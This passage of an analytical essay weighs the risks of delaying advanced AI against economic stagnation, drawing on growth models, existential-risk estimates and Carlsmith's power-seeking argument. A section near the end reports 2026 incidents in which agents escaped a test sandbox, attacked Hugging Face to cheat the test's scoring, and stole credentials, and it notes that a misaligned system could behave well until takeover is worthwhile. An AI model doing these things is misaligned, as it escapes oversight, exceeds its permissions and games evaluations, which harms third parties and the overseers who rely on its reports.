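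MacAskill points out that mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it has got worse, and older statistics also missed much of the value of the telephone, electric light and running water. He adds that economists who tried to correct for free online services found that these services explained only a small part of the slowdown. Lifland doubts that the earlier omissions were larger, because he thinks the internet has helped research more than the telephone did. If he is right, research productivity may have declined more slowly than the statistics suggest, but it would still have declined.

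Lifland also argues that a field can run short of easy discoveries until a new approach opens up more, as deep learning did. But the long-run figures already include the effects of the computer, the internet and modern genetics, and research productivity still fell. Deep learning is also an awkward example here, because the question is what would happen to growth without further advances in AI.

### What existing AI contributes

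AI doesn't need to be transformative to help. When machines take over some research tasks, scientists can concentrate on the rest, which has much the same effect as hiring more scientists. In a model that Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, presents, the long-run growth of technology is

(growth in the number of scientists + yearly gain from automation)/β.

If the number of scientists shrinks by 1% a year and β is 3, automation has to add 4% a year to keep technology growing at 1%. Any gain above 1% a year would prevent a plateau. In this model, the gain depends on what share of the remaining human tasks machines take over each year, and on how much the tasks that still need people slow down the rest. With a moderate value for the second factor, automating 2% of the remaining tasks each year would provide the full 4%.

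Machines have been taking over tasks for 150 years, yet growth in US income per person has stayed at about 2% a year. Past estimates of research productivity already include whatever help computers gave researchers, and without that help, productivity might have fallen faster. AI therefore improves on the outlook those estimates imply only if it automates research faster than older technologies did.

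Some evidence suggests that existing AI tools could delay stagnation. In October 2025 Jones reported productivity gains of 25% in software, and coding tools have improved since then. A one-off gain of 25% in every field of research would equal about seven years of the 3% annual growth in research effort that steady progress requires, or offset 22 years of a 1% annual decline in the number of scientists. But writing code is only part of research, and a laboratory that can design a drug in an afternoon still has to wait years for clinical trial results.

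Jones mentions a pessimistic possibility in which AI is just the latest great idea, after electricity and the semiconductor, to keep growth at 2% for a while longer. That would make it easier to justify delaying advanced AI, because today's systems, or modest improvements on them, could hold off stagnation without anyone building a system that could take over most intellectual work.

Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. If AI spreads at a similar pace, existing systems will keep adding to growth for decades, even during a pause in building more powerful ones. This is a reason to put the chance of stagnation during such a pause below the 2022 figures, though nobody can yet say by how much. A ban that also withdrew existing systems would lose this added growth.

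### Short delays and long ones

MacAskill's 52% works out to about a 0.9% chance of stagnation a year if spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, and Lifland's 25% to about 0.4%. MacAskill's annual figure is close to the 1% in the earlier worked example. But an even spread makes stagnation as likely to begin in 2027 as in 2097, whereas falling birth rates reduce the number of researchers over generations.

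Even if the research force began to shrink by 1% a year today, it would be only 2% smaller after two years. Growth would have fallen from 1% to about 0.93%, and income would be less than 0.1% below its level under steady growth. After ten years, the income shortfall would be 1.6%. Most of it would occur even with a constant research force, because ideas would still get harder to find.

A delay of a year or two therefore adds almost nothing to the risk of stagnation through population decline, and s should be far below 0.4% for a delay that short. For a delay of 50 years or more, rates of 0.4% to 0.9% are less unreasonable, especially towards the end of the period.

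Stagnation can have causes other than population decline, and some of them may work faster. The Islamic world led in science for centuries, but its progress slowed markedly at some point between 1200 and 1400. Historians still dispute when and by how much, and some blame invasion while others blame a turn from science towards theology. A modern political turn against technology could also come quickly, and a campaign to stop AI might contribute to it. Anyone who argues for a high value of s over a short delay has to point to a faster cause, because population decline is too slow.

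## How long stagnation would last and what it would endanger

The harm from stagnation depends heavily on how long it lasts. The longer it lasts, the more time there is for a war or engineered plague to end humanity, which is the main reason people who care about the distant future worry about stagnation.

### The expected length

MacAskill argues for a long expected duration with an example that Lifland quotes in *My take on What We Owe the Future*. Suppose there is a 90% chance that stagnation lasts a couple of centuries and a 10% chance that it lasts ten thousand years. The expected length is then

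0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,180 years.

The unlikely case contributes 1,000 of those years. If its probability fell from 10% to 2%, the expected length would drop to 396 years, although a couple of centuries would still be by far the most likely outcome. A less likely but much longer stagnation can matter even more. A 1% chance of one lasting a million years would add 10,000 years to the expected length.

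Lifland expects stagnation to last 600 years on average and gives less than a 2% chance to a stagnation of 10,000 years or more. He is 70% confident that the expected length is below 1,000 years. If a 10,000-year stagnation had exactly a 2% chance, it would contribute 200 of his 600 years, and the other cases would average about 400 years. His figures imply a longer ordinary stagnation than MacAskill's example does, and his average is lower only because he thinks the extreme case is much less likely.

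### How a stagnation could end

Growth can resume for everyone if a single country restarts sustained progress. As long as the world contains many societies with different and changing cultures, one of them will probably do so. MacAskill worries that people already live, to a significant extent, in one global culture. If that culture turned against science, there might be no other culture to restart growth, and a world government could make the hostility harder to escape.

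Lifland replies that cultures still differ a lot, and that they have converged because of powerful new technologies, which a stagnant world would lack. He gives less than a 5% chance that the world becomes culturally uniform and stays so for millennia. MacAskill partly agrees, saying in the end notes to What We Owe The Future that only artificial general intelligence could lock in values permanently, and a stagnant world wouldn't have it. He expects a culture that restarts growth to emerge at some point over many thousands of years. Neither argument supports endless stagnation, though MacAskill's allows for a very long one.

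Population decline makes stagnation harder to end, and a government would have little economic reason to rebuild the population. MacAskill estimates that more births would make a country richer only after hundreds of years, so parents would need other reasons to have larger families.

Some groups, such as the Amish in Hanson's forecast, do have other reasons, and Lifland expects the few cultures with high birth rates to make up most of the population eventually. A group of one million would reach a billion in about 350 years if it grew by 2% a year, or about 700 years at 1%. Both are much closer to Lifland's 600 years than to ten thousand. But such a group might keep its birth rate high by rejecting the schooling and city life that produce scientists, in which case the population would recover long before research did.

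Lifland thinks a very long stagnation would most plausibly come from a series of catastrophes that keep interrupting the recovery. MacAskill's notes show why one collapse would make another more likely. Suppose people think there is a 90% chance that civilisation is sturdy, with a 1% risk of collapse per century, and a 10% chance that it is fragile, with a 40% risk. The risk of collapse in the first century is then about 5%. A collapse would be strong evidence that civilisation is fragile, which would raise the risk of a second collapse after a recovery to about 33%.

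Fuel could also limit the number of recoveries. In 2010 the world's remaining surface coal held about 7,800 exajoules of energy, slightly more than people took from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. That might power one more industrialisation, but probably not several. Lifland concludes that preventing catastrophes, or building refuges from which people could recover, would do more to prevent this kind of stagnation than efforts to keep technology advancing.

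A stagnation caused by a ban on AI would probably be shorter than one with another cause, because people could end it by lifting or breaking the ban. Ending it would become harder over time, since a shrinking population might lose the factories and skills needed to make advanced chips.

### The yearly danger from causes other than AI

Even a small yearly risk adds up over centuries. MacAskill's notes cite a calculation by the international relations scholar Bear Braumoeller that if a major war between leading states has a 2% chance of starting each year, there is still about a 25% chance of seventy years without one. At the same rate, a 600-year stagnation would include about twelve such wars. Humanity might be able to recover from most of them, but failing to recover from even one would be permanent.

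A probability P over T years corresponds to a yearly background risk of b = −ln(1 − P)/T. The best-known estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). He puts the chance of existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, including 10% from AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*). Excluding the risk from AI leaves about 7%, or roughly 0.07% a year, nearly half of it from engineered pandemics.

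According to 80,000 Hours' *#72*, Ord also thinks that wars between great powers effectively contribute more than one percentage point of existential risk over the next century, more than all natural dangers combined. He warns readers to treat his figures as a guide to the right order of magnitude, not as precise, in a passage from *The Precipice* quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*. Any value of b from 0.02% to 0.2% would be roughly consistent with that description.

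Other forecasters give lower numbers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts debated with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 0.38% chance that AI would cause it. The median expert gave 6% and 3%. Subtracting the second median from the first gives a crude estimate of the extinction risk from other causes, about 0.008% a year for the superforecasters and 0.04% for the experts. These figures cover only extinction, so they omit outcomes such as a permanent tyranny.

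MacAskill's notes combine November 2021 forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus into a 0.6% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least 95% of people by 2100. That is about 0.008% a year, less than a quarter of Ord's rate for engineered pandemics, even though it also counts some pandemics that would leave enough survivors to rebuild.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) sets today's existential risk at about 0.1% a year in its main example, following a figure that the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007. It also cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, is below one in 870,000 a year. Nearly all the danger therefore comes from things people have built or might build. At the natural rate, a thousand years of stagnation would add only about 0.1% of natural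 risk.

The table shows the probability that a catastrophe strikes before a stagnation ends, which is L in the break-even formula.

| Yearly risk (b) | Close to the estimate of | 100 years | 600 years | 1,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | Superforecasters | 1% | 6% | 10% |
| 0.07% | Ord, without AI | 7% | 34% | 50% |
| 0.1% | Stern | 10% | 45% | 63% |

All of these estimates are far below the 1% a year used in some earlier worked examples. A rate that high is hard to defend as the risk to humanity as a whole.

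Putting the expected length of stagnation into the formula also overstates the danger. In MacAskill's example, stagnation has a 90% chance of lasting 200 years and a 10% chance of lasting 10,000, so its expected length is 1,180 years. With b at 0.07%, a stagnation of exactly 1,180 years would have a 56% chance of ending in catastrophe, but the overall probability across the two cases is only 22%. The 10,000-year case accounts for most of the expected length, but it has only a 10% chance of happening, so it can add at most ten percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, however long it lasts.

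Lifland's figures give a danger of about 26% if the other 98% of his stagnations all last about 400 years. That is slightly higher than MacAskill's figure, even though Lifland expects stagnation to last about half as long. Lifland concludes that MacAskill overrates the extinction risk from stagnation about tenfold, partly because he thinks MacAskill's expected length is about 1.5 times too long. At this value of b, the difference in length may not matter, and almost all of the disagreement comes from how likely they think stagnation is.

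MacAskill adds that stagnation would only postpone dangerous inventions, so the risk during stagnation comes on top of the risk people would face from those inventions once growth resumed. Whoever restarted growth might also have very different values from people today, a possibility the formula does not include.

### Passing through danger faster

The table assumes that the yearly risk never changes, but new technology could raise or lower it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this by making the yearly risk, δ, depend on the level of technology, A. Adding up δ over all future years gives the cumulative risk X, and the probability of surviving forever is e<sup>−X</sup>. Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if X is finite, which requires δ to fall towards zero fast enough.

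If technology stops advancing, even at a level that carries only a small risk, X grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain, as in Binder's model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but people would live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and enough repeats would presumably destroy humanity.

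The argument for speed comes from adding up the same risk in a different way. Instead of counting year by year, one can count by level of technology:

X = ∫ δ(A<sub>t</sub>) dt = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA.

The rate dA/dt is the speed of progress, so dividing by it gives the time spent at each level. Each level therefore contributes its yearly risk multiplied by the years spent there. This is why, in the ladder analogy, the faster climber is safer when the danger adds up year by year.

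In this model, speeding everything up either reduces the total risk of catastrophe or leaves it unchanged. Faster progress may make the next few years more dangerous, because riskier technologies arrive sooner. But people also spend less time at each level of technology and reach the safe levels sooner. If no level is ever safe enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed.

### Why richer societies might buy more safety

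That model gives no reason to expect the danger to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer one in a second model, in which a government chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. The government might ban a risky production process or pay for a system that detects pandemics early. New technology always raises the danger if the government does nothing, but it also makes people richer.

When people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them and the future they could lose is less valuable, so the government accepts a rising yearly risk. As they get richer, another dollar of consumption adds less to their lives and survival becomes worth more. The government then starts to give up consumption for safety, and eventually the risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some have found in pollution.

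Humanity has a chance of lasting only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly as people get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure how quickly it falls with γ, and find that γ must be greater than 1, so that doubling consumption more than halves the value of another dollar. They use 1.5, a typical estimate in macroeconomics. It must also be possible to reduce the danger by holding consumption constant and spending all the gains from new technology on safety.

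In the paper's main example, the danger to humanity rises until about the middle of this century. In the long run it falls by about 0.4% a year, halving roughly every 170 years. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

That gain is small compared with the possible effect of delay on the risk from AI. In this example, ten years of stagnation with a yearly risk of 0.1% would lower the chance of survival by about 0.65 percentage points. If those ten years made the launch of advanced AI even one or two percentage points safer, the delay would raise the overall chance of survival. A permanent halt, however, would reduce that chance from 65% to zero.

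Catastrophe can become certain even if growth only slows. If technology advances ever more slowly, safety spending may grow too slowly as well. With the values in the example, avoiding certain catastrophe requires technology to increase more than 32-fold each time the elapsed time doubles. In Jones's model with a constant number of researchers, it would eventually increase only about 1.26-fold each time. Income would keep rising, but the yearly risk would fall too slowly for humanity to survive indefinitely.

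### Where the argument for speed stops

The result applies when everything that affects the danger speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while other technology speeds up. Humanity can survive if the dangerous technology advances slowly enough, but accelerating it alone can make catastrophe certain. Bringing advanced AI forward by two years would be this sort of acceleration if the laws and institutions that govern it still arrived on the original date. The paper's main result is therefore not enough to support a proposal to speed up AI.

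They also assume that the government balances safety against consumption sensibly. They acknowledge that actual policy may fall far short, and that a severe and lasting failure could reverse the result. They don't think their argument counts against regulation, since growth makes the world safer in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. They say their paper offers no support for the opposite view, that society should never give up much consumption for safety, and mention Andreessen's manifesto as a possible example of that view.

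The biggest limit concerns transition risk, which comes from developing a technology rather than having it. Suppose that doubling the speed of progress multiplies the yearly danger by 2<sup>ζ</sup>. It also halves the time spent developing each technology, so the total danger changes by a factor of 2<sup>ζ−1</sup>. Doubling the speed then cuts the total by about 29% if ζ is 0.5 and raises it by about 41% if ζ is 1.5. If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, as on the ladder where each rung carries a fixed risk.

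If the danger comes only from developing new technology, stagnation is the safest course, because development stops. The claim that stagnation makes catastrophe inevitable holds only if existing technology remains dangerous, which is plausible for nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. But if almost all the remaining danger lies in building superintelligence, a long stagnation before anyone builds it might help humanity survive longer.

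Faster development looks better if the government responds sensibly to risk, even when the risk is transitional. Once the government has begun to spend on safety, faster development reduces the total danger for any ζ below 5, given the values in the main example. But this partly depends on safety measures that protect against many risks at once. Testing waste water for new viruses works equally well however many laboratories are running experiments, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the overall effect of speed on transition risk ambiguous.

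### If progress brings the end forward

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Ord considers what would happen if science, culture, institutions and everything else moved one year ahead and stayed there. He points out that whether this is a lasting gain depends on what eventually ends humanity. Economists usually count it as one because people enjoy each improvement a year sooner.

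Suppose the quality of life in five successive periods is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a total of 15, and then humanity ends. Moving progress forward by one period means that people skip the first. If the end comes on a fixed date, they gain a later period with a quality of 6, and the total is 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 20. If progress causes the end, the end also comes one period sooner, and the total is 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14. Ord compares the second case to skipping an early track on an album that gets steadily better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

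Faster progress wouldn't change when an asteroid strikes or the sun dies, but it could hasten a war with new weapons or the exhaustion of resources. Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he is not arguing that progress is bad. He shows that the historical benefits of progress can't settle whether faster progress would be good, because they aren't evidence about whether progress also shortens the future.

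Ord's second case seems to contradict Trammell and Aschenbrenner because the two arguments make different assumptions about danger. In Ord's example, a fatal invention kills everyone soon after its discovery, however quickly people reached it. In the state-risk model, people risk being killed for as long as they stay at a dangerous level of technology, so moving through it faster reduces the total risk. A launch of advanced AI that goes fatally wrong fits Ord's example, while the yearly danger of nuclear war fits the state-risk model.

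Ord notes that his argument does not affect the claim that progress is better than stasis. Someone can accept the argument and still think that a permanent halt would be terrible.

### Doubts that the danger will pass

Stagnation is an existential threat mainly if continued progress would eventually make humanity safer. Many writers believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", a period of high risk that will end when people learn to control their new powers. But the philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who believe today's risk is high need a good reason to expect it to fall very low soon, and that the reasons given are weak.

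In his calculations, the value of reducing existential risk depends heavily on how short the dangerous period is. If the risk stayed at 20% per century forever, humanity could expect only about four more centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth a tenth of a century of human life. The same cut would be worth 16 centuries if the risk stayed at 20% for two centuries and then fell to 0.1% per century. It would be worth 2.8 centuries if the dangerous period lasted ten centuries, and only a tenth of a century if it lasted fifty.

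In the same model, at this level of risk, a stagnation that added eight centuries of danger would reduce humanity's chance of reaching safety by about 83%. But if safety never comes, stagnation can't delay it, and would do much less harm to humanity's long-term prospects. People who fear stagnation for the sake of the distant future therefore also have to defend the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the current period of high risk will end.

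Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom will end the danger, because people who expect it to rarely explain how it would reduce risk so sharply. Better international cooperation might help, but a country with 5% of the world's people would already bear 5% of the loss from extinction. Acting for all of humanity would therefore give it at most twenty times as much reason to prevent a catastrophe, while the risk would have to fall by a much larger factor.

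He also criticises an earlier version of the Kuznets-curve argument, which Aschenbrenner published in 2020. In that model the danger came from consumption, whereas most people who worry about extinction fear technologies such as engineered viruses. In the 2024 model the danger depends directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this model withstands his criticism.

Other objections are harder to avoid. Safety research can itself be dangerous, because a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Governments also tend to spend too little on protection that benefits every country, since each would prefer the others to pay. If they underspend no matter how rich they become, growth may never make the world safe.

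Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the time of perils, for example by allowing one authority to manage all the other risks. Many advocates of faster development rely on this possibility. If they are wrong and the other dangers would continue at the same rate after a successful launch, delaying advanced AI by a year adds no existential risk from them. The break-even formula should therefore include only the part of b that advanced AI would remove. If Ord's 0.07% is right and AI would eliminate half of it, the rate to use is 0.035% a year.

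## How likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe

Anyone who estimates the danger from advanced AI has to say what counts as a catastrophe, by what date it would happen, and whether the estimate assumes that somebody builds advanced AI. People often leave one of these out. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three estimates from people who have worked at leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk at about 50% but names no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The three may disagree less than they appear to, since Williams's estimate depends on a condition that the other two may consider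 unlikely.

Some estimates cover only extinction, while others include permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but never regain control of their future. Many cover only a takeover by misaligned AI, but the transition risk in the break-even formula also includes a dictator using AI to take power permanently. In the end notes to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill says he worries much more about bad human values becoming permanent than about an AI takeover, so his takeover estimate leaves out much of what concerns him.

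### Risk if AI arrives

In 2022, MacAskill put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover this century at about 3%, and Lifland put it at 35%. But Lifland also gave transformative AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, against the 33% he inferred for MacAskill. Dividing one probability by the other gives the risk if AI does arrive:

- MacAskill: 3/33, or about 9%;
- Lifland: 35/80, or about 44%.

The gap shrinks from almost twelvefold to about fivefold. MacAskill's 3% was low partly because he thought AI would probably not arrive.

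The formula needs the conditional figure, because r is the risk of catastrophe if the technology is built. In the earlier example, with a 1% yearly chance of a 300-year stagnation, the break-even risk was 3.5%. At MacAskill's 3%, it would be best to launch at once, while at 9% it would be best to wait nearly ten years.

Even the conditional figures aren't quite r<sub>0</sub>, the risk if AI is built now. Lifland's 44% averages over every launch date between 2022 and 2100, and some of those dates leave decades for safety work. If that work helps, he should put the risk of a launch today above 44%.

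### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, broke the question into six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability of each step, assuming all the earlier ones had happened. The steps concern what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

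Lifland gave his own estimates for the same steps in *My take on What We Owe the Future*, with a deadline of 2100 instead of 2070.

| Step | Carlsmith, by 2070 | Lifland, by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 75% |
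| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 80% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5% | 35% |

Lifland's total comes from multiplying his six figures:

0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.35.

The running total is 68% after the second step, 51% after the third, 46% after the fourth and 37% after the fifth.

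The third step concerns how developers make AI, which is by searching for a system that scores well on some measurable test, without directly choosing its goals or fully understanding them. Carlsmith expects perfect alignment to be very hard, but he gives this step only 40% because developers may not need perfection. Training systems against any visible power-seeking might prevent many problems, and tests might expose most of the rest before release. Lifland gives 75%. He compares the task to a child having to hire an adult to run the child's company. He sees little hope in existing alignment methods and mainly hopes that less dangerous AI could do some of the alignment research.

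The fourth and fifth steps depend on how people respond to early failures. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but still far short of the end of human control. Carlsmith thinks governments and companies might contain the problem even after that much damage. Lifland was more persuaded by Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report and suspected that few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. If so, people would get little warning between a serious failure and a fatal one.

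The total is the product of the steps' probabilities, so halving any one of them halves the total. If Lifland adopted Carlsmith's 40% for the third step, his total would fall from 35% to 19%. If he also adopted Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth, it would fall to 9%. Those two steps explain most of the sevenfold gap between his total and Carlsmith's. Raising the probability of a step that is already close to certain changes the total little. If Lifland were certain of the sixth step, his total would rise only to 37%.

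If APS systems become possible, so that the first step can be left out, the risk is about 8% on Carlsmith's estimates and 44% on Lifland's. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. If he still gave the first step a 65% probability, his estimate of the risk once APS systems are possible had risen above 15%.

### Does multiplying the steps bias the result?

Yudkowsky calls one version of this objection the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more steps lowers the final probability. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% can give at most 53% to a six-step argument and 28% to a twelve-step one, even if both describe the same events.

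People may also underestimate the later steps because they fail to imagine a world where the earlier ones came true. A world that has already suffered a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI is probably bad at controlling AI, so the fifth step should be more likely there than it seems today. A catastrophe could also skip a step, for example if scientists built an APS system out of curiosity even though there was little money in it. Carlsmith accepts this last point, and he treats his 5% as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

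He replies that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. As a check, he reduced the argument to three steps with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gives about 5%. This is a weak check because, as he admits, he was already used to the six-step version.

Other biases could make his estimate too high. Carlsmith mostly discusses AI risk with friends and colleagues who already worry about it. He also suspects that detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong, whatever probabilities people assign to their parts. When he entered low and high values for each step, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. The method is therefore much more useful for finding where two people disagree than for settling the value of r<sub>0</sub>.

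### What AI researchers say in surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading venues. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

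AI Impacts collected answers for the next edition in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, about 10% replied, and 1,580 responses entered the analysis. On the same question, the median doubled to 10%, but the mean rose only to 18.3%, which suggests a much smaller change. Most people probably answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%.

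The median describes a typical researcher's estimate. But a government that thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because the few who give very high figures might be right.

The question has no deadline, and it doesn't ask respondents to assume that anyone builds advanced AI. Small changes in wording can also have large effects in these surveys, so the median of 10% is only a rough guide to what researchers believe. In the 2024 edition, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later.

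Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that AI Impacts' way of framing the question encourages alarm. A separate study, which Portfolio also describes, gives this some support. Of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. The two studies questioned different people, and someone can take a 10% risk seriously while working on more immediate problems. Still, it would be odd to believe in a one-in-ten chance of human extinction and worry more about something else, so some respondents probably give 10% without thinking much about what it implies.

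Estimates also depend on who is asked. At a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average answer to a similar question was 50.5% before the talk. Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and several gave high estimates. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at no less than 10% and called that figure absurdly high. But SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are overrepresented. AI Impacts probably underrepresents employees of frontier companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues it recruits from.

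Some newer figures can't be compared with older ones because they count smaller disasters as catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in AI and its governance, some of whom nominated themselves. The experts gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if the world adds no further safeguards, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. The survey defined catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina's losses exceeded $100 billion.

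*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models and got a median answer of 10%. The models' answers varied far less than those of human researchers. But language models learn from human writing, including a great deal about this question, so their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond the human surveys.

The 2024 survey also shows that a risk estimate does little to settle how fast AI should be developed. When asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% of researchers chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

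### Why forecasters and specialists disagree

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the median expert. The two groups' estimates did not converge after debate.

Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive could explain part of the gap. But even if the superforecasters had given it only a one-in-three chance of arriving by 2100 and the experts had been certain it would, their estimates of the risk if it did arrive would still be about 1.1% and 3%.

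Forecasters and specialists probably start their estimates differently. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, so a forecaster who starts from past frequencies starts near zero and needs strong evidence to raise the estimate. A specialist may instead start by asking what would stop a system far more capable than people from pursuing the wrong goal. Each can then accept the other's facts and still adjust their own estimate only slightly. People who fear AI are also more likely to become specialists in its dangers, which partly explains the specialists' higher figure.

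Forecasters usually learn from being wrong, but it will be many decades before anyone finds out who was right about 2100. Two people can agree about everything AI will do in the next five years and still disagree completely about the end of the century, so no result in those five years would force either of them to change their mind.

Some forecasters with good records give high estimates. The Samotsvety forecasters gave a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, or about 31% if transformative AI arrives. Lifland expected the group to be very sceptical when they discussed Carlsmith's report, but almost all of them put the risk by 2070 at 5% or more. He says the group mainly chose members for their scores and the quality of their comments. Takeover is a broader category than extinction, which explains some of the difference from the tournament's 0.38%, but probably not all of it, because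 Lifland thinks most takeovers would kill everyone or do comparable damage.

### Evidence from 2026

AI companies usually assess how dangerous a major model is in the safety report, or system card, they publish with it. Their assessments of current systems are much less alarming than the forecasts. OpenAI says its latest model, Astra, is safer than its earlier ones, though it may also be less transparent, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, also says the risk from models now available remains low, Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports.

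He can consistently believe both. A low rating for a current model may only mean that the model is too weak to take over. The rating can then be good evidence about the risk this year while being poor evidence about systems that could do most human work. Good behaviour in tests also becomes weaker evidence of safety as systems improve because, as Carlsmith points out, a misaligned system with long-term goals has a reason to behave well until seizing power is worth the risk of being caught. Each company also has a commercial reason to give its own product a low risk rating.

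The disclosed incidents are more worrying. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and how to cheat it. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know what was happening. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

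Controlled experiments have produced comparable behaviour. Financial Express describes a model that researchers trained in settings where it could exploit flaws in its reward system. In later cyber evaluations, the model broke out of a simulated sandbox, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure to complete its task.

These cases are mostly relevant to Carlsmith's third step, that alignment is hard. They show that capable systems can pursue a goal people gave them by means nobody authorised, and that developers can fail to notice in time. If such incidents are twice as likely when alignment is hard as when it is easy, Carlsmith's 40% for that step would rise to 57%, and his total from 5% to about 7%. Even proof that alignment is hard would raise his total only to 13%, because the later steps would still be uncertain.

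Carlsmith's argument requires only that power be useful for some other goal, even if a system doesn't seek power for its own sake. In the Hugging Face attack, access to the company's computers was useful to agents trying to get a better score. A sceptic can still reasonably call the attack a security failure, because the agents were already in a hacking test and there is no sign in these accounts that they tried to gain lasting control over anyone. The damage was also far less than a trillion dollars.

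Incidents like these could also make catastrophe less likely by frightening people into caution. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build far fewer reactors, and he expects serious AI failures to bring new laws and safety standards. Altman and Amodei both called for a slower pace within two months of the attack. If governments and companies take such measures, the fourth and fifth steps become less likely, even as the third becomes more likely.

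Some experts have nonetheless become more worried. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

### The extremes

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates ranging from less than 0.01% (the AI pioneer Yann LeCun) to more than 95% (Yudkowsky) and 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). It warns that some of these estimates are for extinction and others for permanent disempowerment.

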